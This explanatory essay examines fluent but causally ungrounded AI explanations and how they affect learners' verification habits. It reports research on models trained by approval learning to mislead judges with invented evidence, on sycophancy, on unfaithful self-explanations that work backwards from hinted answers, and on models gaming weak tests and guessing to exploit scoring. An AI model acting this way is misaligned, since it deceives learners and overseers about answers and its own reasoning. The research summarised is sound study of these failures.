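# Fluent AI explanations without causal grounding, and their effects on how learners reason and check

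## What the concern is, and the terms needed to follow it

Language models such as ChatGPT can explain almost any topic a student meets, in clear and confident prose. Much of what they write is correct, but some of it is wrong about what causes what, and the wrong passages can read as smoothly as the right ones. The concern is that learners will believe explanations because they read smoothly, stop checking them, and in time reason less for themselves. Explanation is already a common use of these tools. In *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT*, a survey of US medical students in late 2024, 117 of the 157 who used ChatGPT for their studies had used it to understand difficult concepts or terms.

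### A wrong answer at a medical school

In early 2024, second-year students at the University of Leicester were working through clinical cases when ChatGPT gave them an answer that wrongly described protamine's binding as reversible. Doctors use protamine to neutralise heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting. Protamine is positively charged and heparin is negatively charged, so they bind together, and *Antidotes in Clinical Toxicology* describes the resulting complex as stable and inactive. The mistake is easy to believe because most drugs bind reversibly to their targets. A student who accepted it might expect the heparin to come loose and start working again. The error was noticed only because a lecture had covered the mechanism.

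The episode comes from Taylor, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Classroom*, who observed 45 students over seven sessions, collected 114 screenshots of their ChatGPT conversations and ran four focus groups. The students worked through questions in a digital workbook and could leave once a tutor had reviewed their answers. Many typed or pasted the questions straight into ChatGPT, and could paste its output back. Although the students knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, the researchers rarely saw anyone compare its answers with another source, apart from the tutor's review at the end. The researchers had also asked the students to watch a video on using chatbots well, but none did. One student said "I stopped checking", because the answers had matched the lecture slides almost every time. Students turned to ChatGPT mostly when they were stuck or had run out of other material, which is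 also when they were least able to spot an error. Groups that talked more among themselves often argued over ChatGPT's answers, and many did not use it at all.

The study is small and has obvious weaknesses. Two of the observers were the students' own tutors, and the team encouraged students to try a chatbot in the first session. The study gives no count to support "rarely". Most students used ChatGPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release, lists made-up statements among the failures that have since become less common. The study is decent evidence that students who know about the errors will skip checking in an ordinary classroom. It gives no error rate for current models and did not measure learning, including what students remembered afterwards.

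The concern is a chain of claims: a model produces an explanation that reads well, the learner believes it and does not check it, the learner ends up knowing less or believing something false, and after enough repetitions the habit of checking weakens. Breaking the chain at any point limits the damage. At Leicester, the lecture did this, with the tutor's review as a backup. One step also doesn't guarantee the next. A student could believe a false claim about protamine and still learn more that afternoon than a classmate with a textbook. Each step therefore needs its own evidence, and the Leicester study mostly provides evidence about belief and checking.

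### What a language model is

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Developers train it on very large amounts of data. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the model learns its own strategies during this training, and that developers cannot simply read them from the model. Developers then train it further to give answers that people or automatic graders rate well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes recent gains increasingly to this later stage and to extra computation when the model is in use, rather than to size alone. Because a model must always supply a next word, it guesses where it lacks knowledge unless training has taught it to decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of models make this worse by rewarding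 a guess over an admission of uncertainty. These guesses can produce fabrications, also called hallucinations, which are false statements that the model presents as fact.

### Explanation and correlation

An explanation is an account of what produces an effect. A storm often follows a sharp drop in a barometer's needle, so sailors can use the drop to predict storms, but it does not explain them. Low air pressure causes both the drop and the storm, and pushing the needle down by hand would not cause a storm.

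Some philosophers define causation using the kind of test that pushing the needle provides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes this interventionist account, on which C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. The intervention must affect E, if at all, only by changing C. A randomised experiment is the standard example. A causal explanation therefore lets us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" by working out what the effect would have been under other conditions. Other accounts exist, and some philosophers also ask for a detailed mechanism, but this one has the advantage of supplying a test.

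Without an intervention, even perfect records can leave the cause open. Call the needle A, the air pressure B and the storm C. In reality B causes both A and C. Now imagine a strange world in which the needle moves the pressure and the pressure brings the storm, so that A causes B and B causes C. Both worlds show the same pattern in the data. Needle and storm go together, and for anyone who already knows the pressure the needle adds nothing:

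P(C | A, B) = P(C | B)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* uses this pair of structures to show that different causal structures can produce the same statistics. Moving the needle by hand would show which structure is the real one.

An explanation has causal grounding when it depends on what actually produces the effect, so that it still holds when conditions change. Causal grounding comes in degrees. Under Hooke's law, a spring's pull is proportional to how far it stretches. The law fails once the spring breaks, but it is still a causal explanation within its range. Much of what students learn has similar limits, and these alone do not make an explanation ungrounded.

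### Three things "lacks causal grounding" can mean

The plainest meaning is that the explanation is false of the world. The protamine answer was ungrounded in this way.

A model can also write a true explanation that it cannot apply to a changed case. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time at writing or editing an example. They were wrong a little more than a quarter of the time when judging whether an example fitted the concept, a task where guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then produced lines that did not rhyme. Teachers accept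 a good definition as a sign of understanding because a person who can define a concept that well can nearly always use it, but that inference was unsafe for these models. However, a rhyme scheme is not a causal mechanism, and much stronger models have since replaced all seven.

The remaining meaning concerns the model itself, whose stated reason for an answer may not be the reason it gave that answer. Researchers call the match between the two faithfulness, and *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) contrasts a faithful explanation with one that is merely plausible, or sounds reasonable to people. Anthropic found an example by tracing the computation inside one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. But the explanation the model gave when asked was that it had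 carried the 1.

Faithfulness is not all or nothing either. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured it by prediction. They showed a second model the first model's answer to a question, with or without its explanation, and had it predict how the first would answer a slightly different question. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

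(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 0 means the explanation did not help prediction, and 1 means it made prediction perfect. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, scored between 0.11 and 0.37. So the explanations carry some information about how the models decide. But between 5% and 15% of them led every predicting model to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose carrying on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose swerving when the sexes were swapped.

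For a learner, falsity matters most, because the learner comes away with a false belief. A model's failure to apply its own explanation matters once the learner asks "what if?", as good students do. By then the learner may trust the model somewhat because its first answer was correct, and so be more likely to believe the wrong follow-up.

Unfaithfulness is usually a lesser concern unless a reader treats the stated reasons as evidence for the answer. A child who reads Claude's account of carrying the 1 learns a good way to add, whatever happened inside the model. But when Anthropic gave Claude a hard maths problem with a wrong hint, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer to find steps that led to it. A student can't check such an answer just by seeing that the steps are orderly.

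### Believing and checking

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in a text, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign that the text is true. *Doom Researching* (2026), a conceptual paper, suggests that users may also mistake the clarity of an answer for their own clarity, and so think they understand the subject. Quattrociocchi and colleagues coined the word *epistemia* for the state in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluating a claim.

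Verification means testing an answer against something independent of it, such as a source, a calculation, an experiment, or one's own derivation. Rereading the answer or asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not count. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) notes that when a model apologises and changes its answer, a student cannot tell whether it has corrected a mistake or is just being agreeable. It also finds that students catch obvious errors in familiar subjects but miss subtle ones in unfamiliar subjects, which fits what happened at Leicester.

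Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, according to *Overreliance on AI*, Passi and Vorvoreanu's literature review for Microsoft. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) extends the term to handing over decisions that a person should have kept. The narrower definition is easier to measure, since an experimenter only needs to know which answers were wrong and which ones people accepted. Guidance from Microsoft (2024) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, so a student who rejects good answers also fails that standard. Overreliance is also different from not checking. Someone who never checks a model that happens to be right, whether through luck or a good choice of model, has accepted nothing false.

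Calibration is the match between how much someone trusts an answer and how often such answers are right. A student who is 90% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time is badly calibrated. Persuasive text can widen that gap. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a finding that longer explanations raised people's confidence in AI answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

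The phrase "such answers" matters because a track record may cover only one kind of question. The Leicester student who stopped checking was reasoning sensibly from a track record, but that record covered questions that could be answered from the slides. Students relied on ChatGPT most for questions that couldn't, and a good score on the first kind is little evidence of accuracy on the second.

### Doing well, learning, and keeping the habit

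Even if students do accept some wrong answers, we still need to ask what they lose. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, separate performance, or how well someone does a task at the time, from learning, a lasting change they can use later without help. Cramming, for example, can improve performance without producing learning. They criticize research on AI for often confusing the two. A meta-analysis of 69 studies set out to examine student learning but reported a gain of 0.7 standard deviations in "academic performance", which Yan and colleagues think probably reflects success on the task at hand. In another study, AI assistance improved the feedback students gave their classmates, but the improvement shrank once the assistance was gone.

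An unaided test, which students take without AI, separates what they learned from what the tool did. Students who studied with AI sometimes do better on such tests. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without, and then tested all of them unaided. The students who had used AI scored higher and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted for those who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

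The habit of checking is separate from knowledge, so a knowledge test can miss it. A student might remember exactly how protamine works and paste in the next answer unread, while another might learn little but remain a careful checker. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment on essay writing in which students showed what the researchers called "metacognitive laziness", leaving the AI to do tasks such as comparing a draft with the marking criteria. That finding describes how students behave while they have the AI. To find out whether a habit has weakened, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, give them answers that are sometimes wrong, and see whether they still look anything up without being asked.

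## How a language model produces an explanation, and where the causes can go wrong

A language model is trained first on human text and then on graded answers. Neither stage directly trains it to get causes right, but both usually favour true causes, because most textbook authors get causes right and raters mark down the mistakes they spot. The model can still learn to give a false cause when the writers were wrong or wrote too little about the topic, or when the grader cannot tell that the cause is false.

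### Predicting the next word

Suppose a student asks why protamine stops heparin from working. The model works out a probability for every word that could come next, given the question and whatever it has written so far. (Models really use tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but nothing here depends on the difference.) Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer:

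P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers adjust the model to give text that people wrote as high a probability as possible. They measure its error with a loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. For example, a textbook sentence might begin "Protamine and heparin form a complex that is" and continue with "stable". The loss on that word is about 0.5 if the model gave "stable" a probability of 0.6, and about 2.3 if it gave it 0.1. Developers repeat this over a huge amount of text, adjusting the model slightly each time to lower the loss.

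The loss measures how closely the model's predictions match the textbook, whether or not the textbook describes the chemistry correctly. A false cause raises the loss when the text gives the right one, but lowers it when many texts repeat the same myth. Kalai and colleagues count such copied errors among the sources of fabrication. The loss also gives every word in a sentence equal weight, including the word that carries the causal claim, such as "stable."

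To write an answer, software draws a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The draw usually involves chance, so the same question can bring different answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model isn't being trained at this point, so a false cause brings no penalty. Each word drawn also affects the ones after it. Once the answer includes "reversible", the most likely next sentences fit reversible binding, and the explanation can coherently describe something that doesn't happen.

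### What a record of events leaves open

Accurate text that only records what happened can leave the cause unclear, as the barometer example showed. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, makes this point more exact by sorting causal questions into three levels. The lowest is association, or what seeing one thing tells us about another. For example, a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The next is intervention, or what would happen if we changed something. Researchers write do(X = x) for setting X to the value x from outside, and *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that this overrides X's natural causes. The highest is the counterfactual, or how a past case would have gone if something had been different.

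Suppose half of a school's students go to a revision class. X is 1 for those who go, Y is 1 for those who pass the exam, and Y matches X 80% of the time. Out of 100 students, 40 go and pass, 10 go and fail, 10 stay away and pass, and 40 stay away and fail.

Perhaps the class causes the passes. Sending a student to it then gives a pass with probability 0.8. But perhaps keenness, which nobody recorded, decides both. Call it Z. Half the students are keen and always go to the class, the rest never go, and Y matches Z 80% of the time. The records look exactly the same as before, yet sending someone to the class does nothing. A student picked at random is as likely to be keen as not, so:

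P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

Among students who chose to go, the pass rate is 80% whether or not the class worked. A model trained only on these records would reach the same loss in both cases, so training would not push it towards the real cause.

Answering a counterfactual question takes more than knowing that the class works. Suppose it does work, and Anna went and passed. Would she have failed without it? Perhaps 80% of students pass only if they go and the other 20% pass only if they don't, in which case Anna would certainly have failed. Or each student's results with and without the class could be independent, in which case she had a 20% chance of passing anyway. A school that assigned students to the class at random would see the same pass rates in both cases, 80% with the class and 20% without. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025)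 accordingly describes Pearl's levels as a strict hierarchy.

This argument has a gap when applied to language models, though, because their training text contains far more than bare records. Researchers who assigned students to the class by coin toss would report a pass rate of 80% if the class worked and 50% if it didn't. A model trained on their report would get a lower loss by learning whether the class worked.

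Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a program could learn how to find causes by imitating someone else's experiments. They built small systems of five linked variables and trained an agent on recordings of an expert, who changed each variable to see its effects and then used the results to push one variable as high as possible. In the recordings, variable D never influenced variable E, but the researchers then gave the agent new systems in which D was the main influence on E. The agent ran its own experiments, found the link, and scored close to the best possible result. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any rule based on correlation. The researchers also found that Chinchilla, a language model with no training beyond next-word prediction, could apply strategies of this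 kind when its prompt contained worked examples with explanations.

Sceptics had argued that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data", a phrase Lampinen and colleagues quote from Willig and colleagues. The agent did more than recite, because nobody had ever shown it the link from D to E. But when it met a new system, it had to run experiments because watching alone was not enough. A chatbot explaining protamine to a student has usually run no experiments on protamine and depends on what other people reported. That is fine for the student as long as the reports are plentiful and correct, but it suggests we should expect trouble with causes that few people have written about.

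### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues formalized this suspicion about thin coverage in 2025. They proved that even if every sentence in the training text were true, pretraining would still produce a model that writes some false sentences.

Their proof compares writing with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. The judge sees a mixture in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge. It passes a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is:

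err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term err on the left is how often the model writes something false. The term err_iiv, where iiv stands for "is it valid", is how often it misjudges whether statements in the mixture are valid, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the total the training distribution gives them.

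If the model passes an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes the error at least that often. The same error made up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging mixture, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. If the model rejects valid statements, it has given them too little probability. When δ is small, the missing probability has not gone to statements above the cut-off, so nearly all of it must have gone to errors. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

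Each person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that never saw the date cannot tell them apart, so it misjudges about half the mixture, and the bound implies that nearly everything it writes about that birthday will be false. Under simplified assumptions, the share of such facts that a pretrained model gets wrong is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala made an earlier version of the argument, which did not include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know".

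The theorem applies less directly to causal explanations than it may seem to, because many causes, unlike birthdays, follow from a pattern that a model can learn. The attraction of opposite charges that binds protamine to heparin is one example. The mechanism of a rare drug's side effect, described in a single paper, is much more like a birthday. The proof also counts a response as an error if it contains even one falsehood, so a page of explanation has many more chances to fail than a date does. How often a fact appears in the training data does not fully determine whether a model gets it right. Pretrained models rarely get a country's capital wrong, but they have often invented references to articles, even though authors mention their articles in many places. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute this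 to the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The theorem applies to models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a program that used a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never fabricate anything. Whether a finished model says "I don't know" instead of fabricating an answer depends on what developers reward after pretraining.

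### Training on approval

Developers often continue training by asking people to pick the better of two answers to the same question. They train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to score highly with it. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), penalises a false cause if the rater would have noticed it. Raters notice many errors, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF reduces fabrication, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

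Raters also prefer agreeable answers to correct ones at significant rates, according to a finding by Sharma and colleagues cited in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026). The reward model can then learn to treat agreement as a mark of quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work which found that some kinds of flattery and agreement grow stronger after RLHF. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns that such agreement is most dangerous when researchers show a model their own interpretation and ask for criticism. Students do much the same when they offer their own explanation in a question, such as "so is it because the binding wears off?"

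Approval could also teach a model to sound right when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training a language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. The training used a reward model built from ordinary users' preferences between chatbots. For each question, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. After this training, the share of answers they approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, although the answers were barely more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the judges accepted the wrong answer 70.2% of the time, up from 46.7%.

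Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which exposed the error. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent, its causal fallacies were subtler, and its made-up evidence was more persuasive. One judge accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had invented.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) undermine much of this result. They found that the original code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that it never gave the reward model the stories. When they repeated the training with a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original study it had stayed at about 50%. Wen's team replied that limited information was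 part of a realistic design, since human judges often lack the full story too. Chandna's team reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

The critique seems right about the numbers, so we shouldn't treat the jump to 70.2% as an estimate for ordinary RLHF. But the flaw is informative because a reward model without access to the story could reward only how an argument sounded, and the language model learned to sound good. Once the reward model had the story, it gave higher rewards for being right. The danger is therefore greatest where the judge cannot check the argument. A rater without medical training who compares two accounts of how protamine works is in a similar position. Both experiments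 used older open models, so neither shows how large the effect is in a current chatbot.

### Training on answers that a program can check

For some questions, developers can replace the rater with a program that compares the model's final number with an answer key or runs its code against tests. This works well where the check is thorough. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for actual correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also avoid some errors that earlier models made. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but its reasoning counterpart R1 spelled the word out and found one.

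The checker usually looks only at the final answer. Suppose a model has to name a hot month in Australia, and it answers January because the Earth is then closest to the Sun. Both facts are true, but the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. The model still gets full marks because the checker ignores the explanation. Claude has also worked backwards from a hinted answer, which shows that the steps a model gives can differ from how it reached its result.

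A model rewarded for passing weak checks can produce errors that people miss. In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. One of its programs passed every test that the human judges wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. Most explanations have no answer key, so developers may use another language model to grade them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that such graders favour long answers and often mark fluent fabrications as correct.

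Checking answers also rewards guessing when a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, and a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess earns 0.3 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing is therefore never worse, however poor the odds. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for "I don't know", while the other gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so developers who pick models by accuracy would pick o4-mini.

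The proposed remedy is to state a threshold t in the question and take off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a probability p of being right, answering then pays only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried out this kind of scoring with a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer would have been tempted to drop it. The researchers then added a line to each question offering half a point for declining, which creates the same incentive as taking off one point for a mistake. On the penalty scale, the same safeguard now raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three leading models showed the same pattern. All four also declined more often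 as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, each would have scored better without the safeguard by never answering at all.

Later work suggests that stating the rule is not enough for smaller models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% then made almost no difference. These models were reacting to the wording, so a student who saw one decline would learn little about its chances of being right. *I-CALM* (2026) also put payoffs in the prompt, and Moon reports that the models in *I-CALM* responded much more to the reward for declining than to the penalty for a mistake.

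Better scoring can also prevent wrong causal explanations only when the model is unsure of them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models repeat common human misconceptions, so not every wrong answer is a guess. For example, many people have written that the distance from the Sun causes the seasons. A model that learned this mistake from them could give it a high probability, and then even a heavy penalty for errors would not stop it from answering.

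## How far current models understand the causes they describe

A model can learn false causal claims from its training text, but it also learns many true ones. Researchers disagree about whether it understands them. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models have no grasp of causes even when their explanations are correct. If they are right, a student can expect unreliable explanations as soon as a question departs from the usual wording.

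### The case that models only continue text

In one account of how models write, each word in the vocabulary is a point on a map, with arrows to the words that might follow and a probability on each arrow. The model writes an answer by following a path along these arrows. Nothing on the map marks which paths lead to true explanations, so the model produces right and wrong ones in the same way. On this view, a larger model has finer probabilities but still writes by the same process.

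They then compare human judgement with a model's output at seven stages and find a "fault line", or basic difference, at each. Two of these, causality and metacognition, matter for explanations. They hold that people reason with models of how the world works and can consider how events might have gone otherwise, while language models rely on correlations in text. They also hold that language models have no metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. People can notice their doubts and suspend judgement, but a model has to produce some output, and even "I'm not sure" is just text it predicts as likely. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi compares such a model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body.

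Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also claim that Epistemia persists when the answers are accurate, because the reader still gets a conclusion without having judged anything. No model's score could be evidence against that claim, because it is about readers. Researchers can test the claim about causality, though, because a system that only correlates words should fail when familiar wording stops leading to the right answer.

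The word Epistemia comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which six models were given the text of 2,286 news home pages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models agreed with the rating company NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable, though two models also rejected about a third of the sites it rated reliable. The researchers suspected that the models were relying on association, so they gave them just the web address. Gemini's F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, fell only from 0.86 to 0.78.

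This is good evidence that the model drew on what it had learned about an outlet rather than on the page it was given. But people do this too, and it is often sensible. The comparison with people is much weaker, because 50 people without expert training followed the same steps as a single model, and the researchers could compare the two on only 27 Italian sites. The model identified every unreliable site, while the people's ratings showed no real agreement with NewsGuard's. Loru and colleagues suggest that the people thought about the content while the model matched words, but they measured neither process directly.

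Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about readers but think it rests on an unfair comparison between a person who has colleagues, records and institutions to catch mistakes and a model on its own. People on their own also mistake correlations for causes and fail to suspend judgement. Cabitza and Colombo would instead assess the whole practice. For example, one clinician might ask a bare chatbot, while another uses a system that shows passages from an accredited guideline and requires the clinician to verify each claim before it enters the record. The second clinician is much better protected, even if the same model wrote both answers. This seems a good way to assess a hospital, but it doesn't tell us what the model can do, and a student alone with a chatbot is in much the same position as the first clinician.

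They also find the picture of a walk too crude, because the probability of each word depends on the whole context and on many layers of processing. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors allow for context, but then their picture rules out very little, since even a program that solved equations exactly and typed out the solutions would give a probability to each next symbol. So we can't tell from the way a model produces text whether it works with causes.

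### Causal puzzles with known answers

Early tests seemed to support the sceptics. Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a description of which variables are correlated. According to *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025), ordinary models scored well after extra training on the test's questions but failed when researchers relabelled the variables. New labels don't change the problem, so they should not have affected a model that understood it.

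The best-known test is CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023. A program generates a small causal system, a description of it in words with some probabilities, and a yes-or-no question at one of Pearl's three levels. It then computes the right answer from the system. Scores have risen steeply. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions and measured 55.5% for GPT-3.5, 71% for GPT-4 and 94.7% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on. Guessing would score about 50%.

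A program can score well on CLadder without any causal reasoning. In the revision class example, a question might say that 80% of students who went to the class passed, compared with 20% of those who didn't, then ask whether sending students to the class would raise the pass rate. The answer should depend on whether something like keenness accounts for both numbers. But for CLadder questions of this type, comparing the first two numbers gives the right answer almost every time. Clarke's team trained a random forest, a simple program that sorts cases using many small decision rules, on features such as the length of the question and whether the first number was larger than the second. It scored 87%. Four open language models scored between 52% and 64% at first, and all scored above 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder questions.

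The team also deleted the sentences that set out the causal structure, which formal causal reasoning needs. The scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the team deleted numbers that the answer depended on, the models still beat chance by 11 to 21 points. Small changes in wording could matter more than these deletions. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but got it wrong almost every time after the team removed "hard" from "hard-working".

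Clarke and colleagues make a strong case that the high scores do not show causal reasoning. They think the models were probably trained on CLadder questions and learned their patterns, but their own results don't fit this explanation well. Collider bias is a false link that appears between two causes when we look only at cases with a shared effect. The wording alone determines the answers to CLadder's questions on this bias, so they should be the easiest for a model that has learned CLadder's patterns. The random forest got all of them right, but GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got only 70%.

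On CounterBench, a newer test of counterfactual questions, the random forest scored 79% after training only on CLadder, but every GPT model scored about 50% when prompted for a one-word answer. The researchers accept that the GPT models were evidently not using the same patterns as the forest. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also did equally badly, which is strange given how far apart they are on almost everything else. We shouldn't conclude much about causal understanding from either the 94.7% or the 50%.

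Even a sound puzzle would test only part of a model's causal understanding. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that such tests supply all the information needed for the answer. Outside a test, the hard part is often finding out what causes what.

### Explaining a cause and using it

A better test of understanding is whether a model can apply the concepts it explains. In 2025, Mancoridis and colleagues found that models often failed to apply concepts they had defined correctly. They called this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great. When asked to judge examples they had just written, the models sometimes rejected them. This suggests that the models held conflicting versions of a concept, rather than one consistent misunderstanding that a teacher could find and correct.

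*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and bioreactors, whose output had dropped. A model had 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. It could adjust about 25 controls, whose causal roles the researchers had assigned at random, so knowing about real greenhouses was little help. A fix based on correlations in the records, without testing, would usually fail. In some systems, it would move a control in the wrong direction.

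The researchers graded each fix by running it in the simulation. If U is the system's true output, the share of the possible improvement that a fix achieves is:

(U with the model's fix − U with no fix) / (U with the best fix − U with no fix)

A fix passed if it scored at least 0.9. For the explanation to be correct, the model had to identify the signal that marked the hidden cause and the misleading correlations, and state which way each effective control worked. GPT-6 Astra got both the fix and the explanation right in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Across all 12 models, only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct causal explanation.

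Some of these failures did not come from misunderstanding causes. The two GPT-6 models tested an effective control in the right direction in about 90% of systems, but often missed the right dose or a second control that the fix needed. Each model also saw only its latest result and its own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its rate of complete success rose from 41% in its first run to 56%. A script that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tried them out fixed 51% of the systems, compared with Astra's 53%, so a working fix doesn't require much insight. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems that had two independent causes.

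The models did far better in another part of the test, where they were given the effect to measure and only had to collect and interpret the data. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% of these questions right in their best set-up, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had fixed almost none of the failing systems. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models rely only on correlations between words, since the models had to gather and interpret evidence about systems that nobody had written about before.

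Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, looked for the same gap in real software. In one task, a model, mainly Claude Opus 4.5, tried to speed up programs by adjusting the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the processor. In each of ten rounds, the model received measurements, proposed a cause for the slowness, chose a change and received the result. The changes helped 72% of the time, but the measurement the model had identified as the cause changed as predicted only 41% of the time. In one case, the model's explanation was that it was reducing cache misses, which happen when data are not in the processor's fast memory. The program became about 1% faster, but the miss rate hardly changed.

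The pattern reversed when the task was to tune the training of a small neural network. The model's explanations were correct 90% of the time, but its changes helped only 60% of the time. For example, it correctly identified a new training method as the cause of the network's instability, but its fix increased the network's error.

Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference comes from what the model can observe. Training a network produces direct readings of the relevant quantities, which the model can use to diagnose the problem. Most of what happens inside a processor can't be observed, so the model relies on rules of thumb from its training text. These often work, though not always for the reason the model gives.

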